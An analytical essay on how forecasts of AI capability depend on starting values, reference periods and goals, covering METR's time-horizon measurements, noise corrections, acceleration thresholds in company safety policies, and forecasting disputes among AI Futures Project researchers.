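For Opus 4.6, this gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the standard figure, so doubling the noise variance had lengthened the fitted horizon by about 57%. The 80% horizon rises by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. For models before Opus 4.5, METR found that noise had made little difference to the 50% horizon.

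The weakness of SIMEX is that it uses data with added noise to estimate what the horizon would be with less noise than the original data, where METR has no observations. It also depends on METR's guesses about the amount and form of the noise. In individual simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. Reversing those effects would mean anything from no correction to a 60% cut, the same range that METR says it cannot rule out. With one of the smoothing methods, some of the noisier datasets produced curves that never crossed 50%, so they provided no horizon to extrapolate from.

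Before correction, the logistic curve with a common slope gives a much lower estimate than the standard one, but SIMEX lowers it by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. Reassuringly, the four methods that gave an answer all fall between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after correction. Much of the disagreement between curves seems to arise because the same noisy lengths affect them differently.

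### Decisions about whom to time and how

Some choices, such as which average to use, would change a task's recorded length even if METR could time people perfectly. METR uses the geometric mean of successful times. It calculates that the arithmetic mean would lengthen tasks by about 25% and bring forecasts forward by 1.3 months. Kwa, West and colleagues preferred the geometric mean in METR's first study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), because it predicted AI performance better.

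METR also leaves out people who fail a task, which biases its estimates of task length downwards, since the people who finish a difficult task tend to be those who can do it faster. It could have treated a failed four-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than four hours, but decided against this because many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI, such as boredom or lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to a task where they could expect to earn more.

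Many attempts failed. In the first study, METR kept 286 of about 460 attempts on HCAST, its main collection of longer tasks, after dropping failures and attempts with other problems. The success rate on long tasks was often below half. When METR applied its own method to the people it had timed, their 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers that figure artificially low, but it shows how much the estimate depends on how failures are treated.

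Dropping failures probably makes the longest recorded task lengths too short, whereas noise probably makes them too long. METR has estimated the effect of noise only very roughly and has no figure for the effect of dropping failures, so anyone who applies the SIMEX correction alone may be correcting in the wrong direction overall.

The skill and background of the people timed can matter far more than either. Kwa and colleagues compared METR's contractors with the staff who maintained one of its software projects, using real problems from that project. On the four problems where times could be compared, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

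At a four-month doubling time, a factor of five to 18 adds nine to 17 months to a forecast, but only if the forecast measures its starting value in contractors' hours and its goal in experienced staff's hours. Four small repairs from a single project are thin evidence about month-long tasks. The gap may shrink as tasks lengthen, because reading instructions and learning an unfamiliar project take up a smaller share of the time. METR watched recordings of people working on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes and found that they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

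### Other kinds of work

All the horizons so far concern self-contained technical tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, which are collections of standard test problems. In the spring of 2025, horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming ranged from 50 minutes to a few hours. The horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where an AI operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and moving a mouse.

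A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 21 to 27 months at four months per doubling. METR reached much the same answer from the trend lines, which showed computer use improving at a similar rate but about two years behind.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark of this type, so it had to assume a slope of 0.6, borrowed from its software tasks. It also had to estimate human times from the length of recorded demonstrations. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* offers a rough check. People took a median of about 112 seconds on OSWorld tasks, and the best AI systems at that time succeeded at a little over 40%. That suggests a 50% horizon somewhat under two minutes, compared with about 100 minutes on METR's own tasks that spring.

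OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If one weak skill holds back a whole domain, the gap could close much faster than a steady doubling time implies. However, METR found a similar gap on WebArena, where AI systems can read the underlying structure of a web page, so poor clicking probably isn't the full explanation.

Converting a gap into months assumes the slower domain will grow at the same rate, which is not always true. METR found that Tesla's self-driving system had a doubling time of about 20 months, so a starting value twice too high would put a self-driving forecast off by about 20 months instead of four. For questions about videos, long clips were barely harder for AI than short ones, and METR concluded that a time horizon might not be a suitable measure.

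Physical work may be even further behind. According to METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes at making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours on METR's software tasks. This 60-fold gap equals about two years of progress at a four-month doubling time, but nobody has shown that coffee-making improves at that rate.

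AI performance also varies within technical work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 sources of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each additional source lowered AI success rates by about eight percentage points at a given task length. Success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, which suggests that messier tasks have a lower starting value but the same growth. The evidence doesn't cover tasks as messy as writing a good research paper, which METR thought would have between nine and 15 of these sources. The scored tasks had 3.2 on average, and none had more than eight.

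Some work has no starting value yet. In its November tests, METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations for its researchers. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. With a success rate of zero, there is no horizon to extrapolate from, however quickly AI improves at other work.

### Which disputes move the date

The table gives changes in the 50% horizon and converts each error into a change in arrival date, assuming a doubling time of four months.

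| Source of disagreement | Effect on the starting value | Change in arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | halved to doubled | 4 months later to 4 months earlier |
| Regularization mistake, now fixed | up to 20% lower | up to 1.3 months later |
| Different success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.5 months later |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 3 months later |
| Noise in human times | 0 to 60% lower, perhaps 30% | 0 to 5.3 months later, perhaps 2 |
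| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | 25% higher | 1.3 months earlier |
| Goal stated in maintainers' hours | divided by 5 to 18 | 9 to 17 months later |
| Computer use instead of software | divided by 40 to 100 | 21 to 27 months later |

Some of the corrections remove the same distortion, so their delays should not be added together. For Opus 4.6, a common slope lowers the original 12-hour horizon by about 30%, private tasks by 40% and the noise correction by 36%. If these effects were independent, together they would reduce the horizon to about 3 hours 10 minutes, but METR got 5 hours 36 minutes when it applied all three at once. The combined delay is therefore about 4.4 months, compared with nearly eight if the separate delays were added.

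A delay of that size matters most when the goal is near. With a starting value of 40 hours, month-long tasks are about eight months away and year-long tasks about 23 months away. Halving the starting value changes those figures to about 12 and 27 months. Kwa and colleagues compared the effects of errors in the starting value and in the growth rate for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and was eight doublings from month-long tasks. Halving o1's horizon would have delayed the goal by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would have delayed it by 4.8 years.

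*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is an extreme case. It estimates Opus 4.5's horizon as the task length at which the model's success rate crosses that of the people METR timed. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the estimate falls from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI matches people moves only from early 2026 to late 2026.

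These conversions hold if the error multiplies every task length by about the same factor, because it then shifts every model's horizon equally and doesn't change the growth rate. An error that varies with task length does change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each programming problem would take. METR's contractors needed about 33 minutes for problems that the annotators put at about four, but only slightly longer than the estimate for problems put at two hours. The harder problems are therefore five doublings longer than the easier ones by the annotators' estimates, but only two by the contractors' times. METR calculated a doubling time of about 70 days from the annotators' estimates, half the 143 days it found on its own tasks for models of the same period.

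METR's time estimates for long tasks could contain a similar error, since so few of these tasks have measured times. According to METR, its researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in these estimates would distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025. Timing people on 20 more long tasks would therefore improve a forecaster's starting value more than refining the curve again.

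Naam disputes METR's growth rate as well as its starting value. Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and OpenAI's real work is widening, because the horizon on that work grew more slowly between June and October than forecast. If horizons on real work doubled every eight months and METR's doubled every four, the ratio between them would double every eight months, so correcting the starting value once would not be enough.

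## Which years and which data point the trend starts from

Two forecasters who agree that the best AI system has a 16-hour horizon can still differ by two years on when AI will be able to do year-long tasks, because they measure past growth over different periods.

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three reference periods, on both its old and new task suites. The last column shows how long the seven doublings from 16 to 2,000 hours would take at the new suite's rates.

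| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | From 16 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.7 years |
| since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 2.5 years |
| since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 1.7 years |

Counting from the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, year-long tasks arrive in about January 2030, October 2028 or December 2027.

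The doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the years. For models released since 2023, the new suite shortened it by about a fifth, because it lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. All these figures predate METR's March regularization fix, which would slightly lengthen the two shorter doubling times.

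### The case for recent years

The main argument for using a recent reference period is that AI companies changed how they train models. Since 2024 they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to produce *reasoning models* that work through a problem at length before answering. If that change altered the rate of growth, the trend from 2019 to 2023 reflects an older training method and is a weaker guide to future growth.

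Epoch AI tested this idea on data from 2023 onwards by comparing how well different curves predicted results it had held back. Three of its four measures, including METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast.

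The jump and the faster trend call for different corrections because a jump raises the starting value once, while a faster trend shortens every later doubling. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for two years and also jumps fourfold once in that period. It grows by 5.4 doublings in 24 months, so a forecaster who compares only the first and last values calculates a doubling time of 4.4 months and wrongly projects that rate forward.

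### The case for a longer record

Even a real acceleration can be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) accepts that horizons began doubling about every three and a half months, but predicts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies could scale up reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but once it takes up a sizable share, further growth requires buying more chips.

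After two years at the faster pace, horizons would still be about ten times longer than after two years at the older pace, a gain of about two years of ordinary progress. A forecaster who accepts this argument should combine the newest starting value with the older growth rate. The slowdown has not appeared so far in the reported 50% figures, since November's doubling time was 3.6 months. A commenter on the post pointed out in early 2026 that 80% horizons seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, but METR derives both horizons from a single fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements.

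A trend fitted to a short record also depends heavily on where the record begins. METR's January data include two versions of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March and November 2023, with nearly identical horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two years after the second version, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The doubling time is 151 days on a line from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 and 116 days on a line from the second. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes eight months longer at the slower rate. METR fits its trend through more than two models, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

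The newest model matters even more, because forecasters often use it both to set the starting value and to measure the rate. Suppose the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was half the measured one, and all the other measurements were right. The forecast then includes one more doubling, and the doubling time on the line from the later GPT-4 rises from 116 days to 137. Together these changes push back the forecast date for year-long tasks by more than ten months, nearly three times the delay from the lower starting value alone.

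Such errors matter less when the record is longer. In a January note on time horizons, a lead METR researcher argued that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Even a line through only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 has a doubling time of 162 days in the first case and 196 in the second. The sixfold difference in the starting value changes the doubling time by only about a fifth because the record covers so many doublings.

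The same researcher thought the long-run slope, and the 2030 date it gave for month-long tasks, mattered more than any single model's horizon. That date now looks late, because if AI really had a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, even a seven-month doubling time leads to month-long tasks in early 2028. The long record gave a stable estimate of the average growth rate, but growth over the following two years was much faster.

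### Testing for a break

Choosing a recent period is risky when the forecaster has already seen the chart. A cluster of models that happen to do well can make steady growth seem to bend upward, and a forecaster who starts measuring at the bend will then find fast growth.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 but warns that scores before 2023 are highly uncertain, so nearly half of the earlier period rests on weak data. In METR's series, Epoch found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, and dated it to October 2024.

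OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. An October start to the acceleration fits the view that reasoning models caused it, but an April start is too early for their public releases to explain. Epoch claims only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

A fair test of whether growth sped up compares a single line with two lines that meet at a break. The two lines always fit at least as well, even when growth is steady, so the forecaster simulates many series with steady growth and realistic noise. The forecaster then finds the best-fitting break in each series and counts how often it improves the fit as much as the break in the real data does. If that happens often, chance could easily explain the apparent acceleration.

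Each simulation must include the search for the break date. If a forecaster tries ten unrelated dates, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Real candidate dates share much of the same data, so the risk is lower, but still well above 5%. The forecaster should also report the range of dates that fit almost equally well and project from several of them.

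New data provide a better test, because nobody can choose a break to suit results that do not yet exist. METR's first study suggested that horizons might have started doubling every three to five months in 2024, although only six models supported this, according to the forum post. Later models supported it too. METR's estimate in January 2026 was just under three months, and the figure reported in November was 3.6 months. This is good evidence that growth sped up, though it does not show how long the faster pace will last.

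### Acceleration needs a stated prior rate

A company that claims its rate of progress has doubled has to specify the baseline rate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models, includes such a comparison. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 version of the policy. The criterion requires that Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to research and development, and that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling.

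Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of ordinary progress in one. Its measure "effective scale" combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If effective scale grows ninefold in an ordinary year, it grows 81-fold in a year at double the rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, since research also depends on other inputs.

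Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a later version of the policy, in force since July, whose threshold is instead twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to the research.

The word "fastest" matters because growth in Epoch's index had already nearly doubled in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. Without it, a company could have used the years before April 2024 as its reference period and reported a doubling in 2025 that automation had barely contributed to. The wording doesn't specify how long a rate must last to count as sustained.

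METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much depends on the choice of starting point. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

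Other accounts use different reference periods. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that benchmarks progressed as much in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. Cotra compares the past year with only the 12 months before it. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If an earlier sustained rate were 20% higher than the one METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 times would fall to 1.6 times.

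The estimated acceleration also depends on which recent models are included. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could also be read as showing that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the alternatives.

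Cotra concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already met its criterion. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in a stock-market filing on 10 November, but on different grounds. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". On 9 November, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The criterion allows an expected rate to count, so whether Anthropic has met it depends on a forecast as well as on the historical comparison.

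### Turning the comparison into a threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could apply to any company. They start from wording the leading companies already use. OpenAI's criterion is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but doesn't specify a multiple or a period.

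Anthropic's and OpenAI's criteria turn out to be closer than they look. A year at twice the normal rate yields one extra year of progress. Three months at five times the normal rate yield 15 months of progress in three, which is also one extra year. The equivalence assumes that "several months" means three and that both companies use the same normal rate. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest a common threshold of five times the trend for at least three months:

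$$\frac{C_n-C_{n-k}}{t_n-t_{n-k}} \geq 5r_0, \qquad t_n-t_{n-k}\geq 3\text{ months}$$

Here *C* is a model's capability score, *t* is its release date and *r*₀ is the company's earlier rate of progress. The numbers *n* and *n* − *k* identify the new model and an earlier one from the same company.

The baseline rate of progress, *r*₀, should come from a fixed reference period. Suppose a company's rate of progress rises by half every year. If it always compares itself with the previous year, it will report an acceleration of 1.5 times every year, even though after four years it is moving about five times as fast as at the start.

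They tried the test on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's previous leading model was only two months older, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, released 134 days before it. The score rose from 145 to 161 between the two, or about 43.6 points a year. For *r*₀ they used the rise from 122 to 138 between Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio was 2.66, well below five.

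Almost all of that reference period falls after Epoch's April 2024 break. If *r*₀ had been Epoch's earlier rate of 8 points a year, the ratio would have been about 5.4 and Mythos would have crossed the threshold. This comparison is rough because Anthropic's index and Epoch's use different benchmarks, but it shows that the companies have to agree on which years the reference period covers, as well as keep it fixed.

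The threshold also measures the speed of progress without showing whether AI caused it, although Anterola and colleagues argue that very fast progress may justify extra precautions whatever the cause. And it reflects only past research, because people and earlier AI systems produced the improvement in a new model before that model could help.

### The last observation or the fitted line

A forecaster can apply a growth rate from the most recent measurement or from the current value of a fitted trend line. In Greenblatt's 2025 forecast, the trend reached 16 hours at the end of 2026 and doubled every six months. Continuing that line gives year-long tasks in mid-2030. Starting from the 40 hours reported in November, at the same growth rate, gives them in about September 2029.

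The better starting point depends on whether a deviation from the trend lasts. If a model scores well because the tests happened to suit it, the next measurement will probably fall back towards the line. If it scores well because of a lasting advance, the next model will build on that advance and the line will be out of date.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which advances last. They describe the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*. The logarithm of cost changes by a steady amount each year, the drift, plus a random shock:

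$$y_{t+1}=y_t+\mu+n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the drift and *n* is the shock. Each shock permanently changes the level of *y*, so the forecast starts from the last observation. The drift estimate is the average of *m* past yearly changes. The intermediate values cancel in that average, so the estimate depends only on the first and last observations. The choice of first year therefore matters a great deal, as it did with the two versions of GPT-4.

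The model also gives the size of the likely error. Future shocks add up over the *τ* years of the forecast and contribute a variance of *K*²*τ*, where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The estimated drift has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and an error in the drift repeats every year, which multiplies its variance by *τ*². If the shocks are independent, the total is

$$\text{variance of forecast error}=K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

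The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For longer forecasts, uncertainty about the rate contributes more. With five past changes, the expression in brackets is 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year one, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) is five times larger for the ten-year forecast. Raising the number of past changes from five to 20 cuts the ten-year figure from 30 to 15 and the typical error by about 29%.

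A short record also gives a poor estimate of *K*. When forecasters measure errors in units of the *K* they estimated from the same data, Farmer and Lafond's expected squared error grows by a further factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor doubles the error for five past changes but adds only 12% to it for 20. With three changes or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method with hindcasts on 53 technologies, giving it only the data up to a past date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. They allowed for correlation between shocks. After they rescaled the errors for volatility and forecast length, the errors for many technologies followed roughly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore give a range of likely costs and base its width on how accurate such forecasts have been.

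The formula helps estimate how much error a recent reference period adds. If yearly shocks are independent and growth has not changed, the typical error from a two-year record is 25% larger than from a seven-year record for a forecast two years ahead, and 43% larger for one five years ahead. But if growth has changed, a forecast based on the long record can be badly wrong. Over two years, METR's doubling times since 2019 and since 2024 lead to horizons that differ by a factor of 23. A forecaster with good independent reasons to believe growth has changed should accept the noisier estimate from the short record.

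AI horizons contain measurement noise as well as lasting advances, so they do not fit the random-walk model perfectly. A compromise is to average the last observation and the trend value on a logarithmic scale, giving the observation more weight when the noise is small. METR's intervals extend a factor of two on either side, which implies a typical measurement error of about half a doubling. If real deviations from the trend are typically one doubling, the observation should get 80% of the weight. In the Greenblatt example, the starting value would then be about 33 hours, compared with the reported 40 and the trend's 16.

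### When the record begins too late

The forecasts discussed so far measure growth over time. An *experience curve*, also known as Wright's law, measures it against the total number of units an industry has ever made. Each time that total doubles, the cost per unit falls by the same percentage. The curve requires another starting value, the number of units made before the record begins, which forecasters often do not know.

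Suppose a factory's cost per unit falls by 20% with every doubling of total output. It made 300 units before anyone kept records, then 100 in the first recorded year. An analyst who overlooks the first 300 sees the following.

| True total output | Output on record | Cost per unit | Apparent cut per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | $100 | |
| 800 | 500 | $80 | 9% |
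| 1,600 | 1,300 | $64 | 15% |
| 3,200 | 2,900 | $51 | 18% |

Going from 100 to 500 units is 2.3 doublings by the analyst's count but only one in reality, so learning looks less than half as fast as it is. From the first two rows, the analyst would predict that the cost will fall from $80 to $40 at about 74,000 units, when it would actually do so at about 6,900. Overestimating the earlier output makes learning look too fast. If the analyst assumed 900 earlier units, the first two rows would imply that the cost falls 37% per doubling.

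The missing units also make learning appear to speed up. They matter less as recorded output grows, so the apparent cut rises from 9% to 18% even though the factory learns at a constant rate. Someone looking for a break in this series could find one caused only by the count starting late.

If production was already growing at a steady percentage before the records began, the analyst can estimate the missing total by dividing the first year's output by the annual growth rate. If first-year output was 100 units and growth was a third a year, the estimate is 300 earlier units, which is correct here. The estimate depends on growth having been steady, so the analyst should repeat the forecast with higher and lower totals.

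A forecast against calendar time, often called a generalised Moore's law, avoids the problem because it does not use total output. It may lose little accuracy. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods in hindcasts and finds that their errors have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

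## Goals defined by what a system can do

Better records can reduce uncertainty about a starting value, but no records exist for a goal that no system has reached. METR's older suite had no task longer than 30 hours, yet forecasters using METR's time-horizon scale have set goals of months, years and even centuries. Each goal is also meant to represent an ability, such as replacing a company's programmers, and nobody has observed which time horizon corresponds to that ability.

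Human performance does not supply an obvious number to use as the goal. According to AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, people do not seem to have horizons in the way AI does, because they can treat a big project as a series of smaller ones. The post considers two candidates, a human lifespan of about 80 years and infinity, and finds neither very principled.

METR chose a one-month horizon for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would exceed humans at writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to create value after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do. The second reason is weaker because METR's tasks are self-contained and test little of that learning.

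### Two thresholds for a superhuman coder

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and Nikola Jurkovic, who worked at METR, set the same goal at very different levels in their work on *AI 2027*. Their *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. This system can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, in a thirtieth of the time, and the company can run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic added a separate delay for meeting the speed and computing requirements, so the time horizon only had to represent the ability to do the work.

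Both started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. The table assumes steady growth.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required horizon, median | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| 80% interval | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10.0 |
| Time needed | 73 months | 45 months |

The two medians differ by a factor of 80. That is 6.3 doublings, or about 28 months.

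Lifland first judged that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six months on real work, measured by how long the best people would take. He then raised this to ten years on METR's scale, because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, above all poor feedback, and because the people METR timed were less expert and less familiar with the code than a company's own engineers. He also noted that METR's scoring is sometimes stricter than in real life, which would lower the requirement. The 1,200-year upper bound allows for the possibility that METR's tasks are a very poor proxy for real work.

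Jurkovic put more weight on how badly people do by METR's measure. The people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI with a horizon no longer than that might beat humans at many coding tasks. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues, and he considered ten years a sensible upper bound. But these reasons support a less demanding goal than the one he was forecasting, which was an AI that could do every coding task the best engineer does.

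Most of the disagreement comes from Lifland's conversion to METR's scale. Without it, his six months would be four times Jurkovic's figure, a difference of two doublings or nine months. The 20-fold conversion adds another 4.3 doublings, or 19 months. The conversion is also the part of the disagreement that evidence can test. Greenblatt estimates that horizons inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which suggests a smaller conversion, at least for tasks of the lengths AI can do now. A factor of three would have lowered Lifland's requirement to 18 months and brought his date forward by about a year.

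In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the physicist and blogger titotal (2025) objected that the forecasters entered the 15-minute starting value with no uncertainty. The objection is fair, but an error of a factor of two in that value would have moved the date by only 4.5 months, whereas Lifland's interval for the goal covers 13.8 doublings, or more than five years.

Despite their different goals, both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method. Their model accounted for AI speeding up research and included a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. If doubling times shrink at that rate, the 80-fold difference between the goals adds only about eight months.

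Lifland trusted a second method more, because it replaced the single high threshold with a list of abilities. It starts from the point at which AI roughly matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters estimated how long AI would take to go from there to month-long projects with clear instructions and ready-made tests, and after that to larger codebases, vaguer instructions and several projects at once. They still disagreed, but each estimate referred to a specific ability that someone could test. Jurkovic estimated that AI would take three months at 2024's rate of progress to learn to work without ready-made feedback, while Lifland estimated six months and forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18.

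### Lowering the bar in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, forecasts the Automated Coder, which it defines as AI that, working alone with 5% of a company's computing power, would be as productive as all of the company's human coders working without AI. Kokotajlo wrote that he did not know whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for this or whether 100 years would be necessary, a difference of about ten doublings.

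Kokotajlo's median requirement was three years. In the update for the first quarter of 2026, he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The forecasters also switched to METR's newer task suite and added three recent models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Together, these changes made his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, moving it to mid-2028. AI Futures Project listed these reasons but did not say how much each contributed.

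Simple arithmetic can bound how much of the change in the forecast comes from the lower requirement. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings. If growth is steady, that brings the forecast date forward by about six months at the new doubling time, or nine months at the old one.

The true effect in the model is probably smaller. Lifland, whose own median requirement was 125 years, explained his disagreement with Kokotajlo in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project blog. Starting from Kokotajlo's settings, he lengthened the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5, which moved the forecast date from June to October 2028. Raising the requirement from one year to 125 then moved it to December 2029. Those seven extra doublings took only 14 months, or two months each, because later doublings in the model are faster. At that rate, Kokotajlo's cut to the requirement would have shortened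 the forecast by about three months. The lower requirement therefore probably accounts for three to nine months of the shift, and the new data and faster doubling time for most of the rest.

Opus 4.6's measured horizon raised the forecast's starting value and supported a shorter doubling time, and its impressive performance also led Kokotajlo to lower the goal. Lowering the goal is reasonable if the model proved more useful in practice than its horizon suggested, since a given horizon would then represent more ability than he had thought. But if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted some of the evidence twice.

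Lifland thought he and Kokotajlo disagreed about the requirement mainly because Kokotajlo would accept a lower success rate and believed the necessary tasks were shorter. Part of the disagreement about length depends on whether tasks are measured in calendar time or labour. A project that takes 20 engineers six months requires ten years of labour. Kokotajlo also argued that an Automated Coder need not handle the longest tasks at first, if its horizon grows fast enough to stay ahead of the tasks it encounters. Lifland said he did not fully understand this argument.

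The definition is also open to dispute. In its popular version, a company must choose between dismissing its engineers and giving up AI. One reader of the update objected that no company actually faces this choice, and that losing the engineers could be anything from a catastrophe to a saving. The forecasters accepted the weakness but thought every alternative they had considered was worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll, which would at least be observable.

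### Success rates

A goal also needs a success rate, and the starting value has to use the same one. In the first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. For Opus 4.6 the ratio was closer to a tenth. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is an 80% horizon. If the 40 hours reported in November is a 50% horizon, a forecaster who started from it would count 5.6 doublings to one year. If the matching 80% horizon is four to eight hours, the correct count is eight or nine, and the forecast is 8 to 12 months too early at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

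Lifland and Jurkovic chose an 80% success rate partly by judgement and partly because METR already reported it. They reasoned that an AI with the same mix of strengths as human programmers would need a rate somewhat below 50%, because METR bases a task's length on the average time of people who succeed, and many equally skilled people would take longer or fail. But current AI's skills are much more uneven, and they thought it might need over 90% to make up for its weak spots. They expected a superhuman coder to be more rounded than current AI, so they settled on 80%. On METR's curve, requiring 90% instead would delay their forecast by five to nine months, depending on the slope.

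Very high success rates are a different problem. On METR's logistic curve, the horizon at any success rate *p* is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope. For a model with a 12-hour 50% horizon, this gives a 99% horizon of about seven minutes if *β* is 1 and 20 seconds if *β* is 0.6. The two slopes disagree by a factor of 21, more than four doublings, before anyone has tested a single task at that level.

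METR considers 99% horizons impossible to estimate without much larger and better collections of tasks. It would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, and even these would produce only about three failures at a 99% success rate. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors, because if 2% were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and METR would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Yet some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. For such work, forecasters have no measured starting value or trend.

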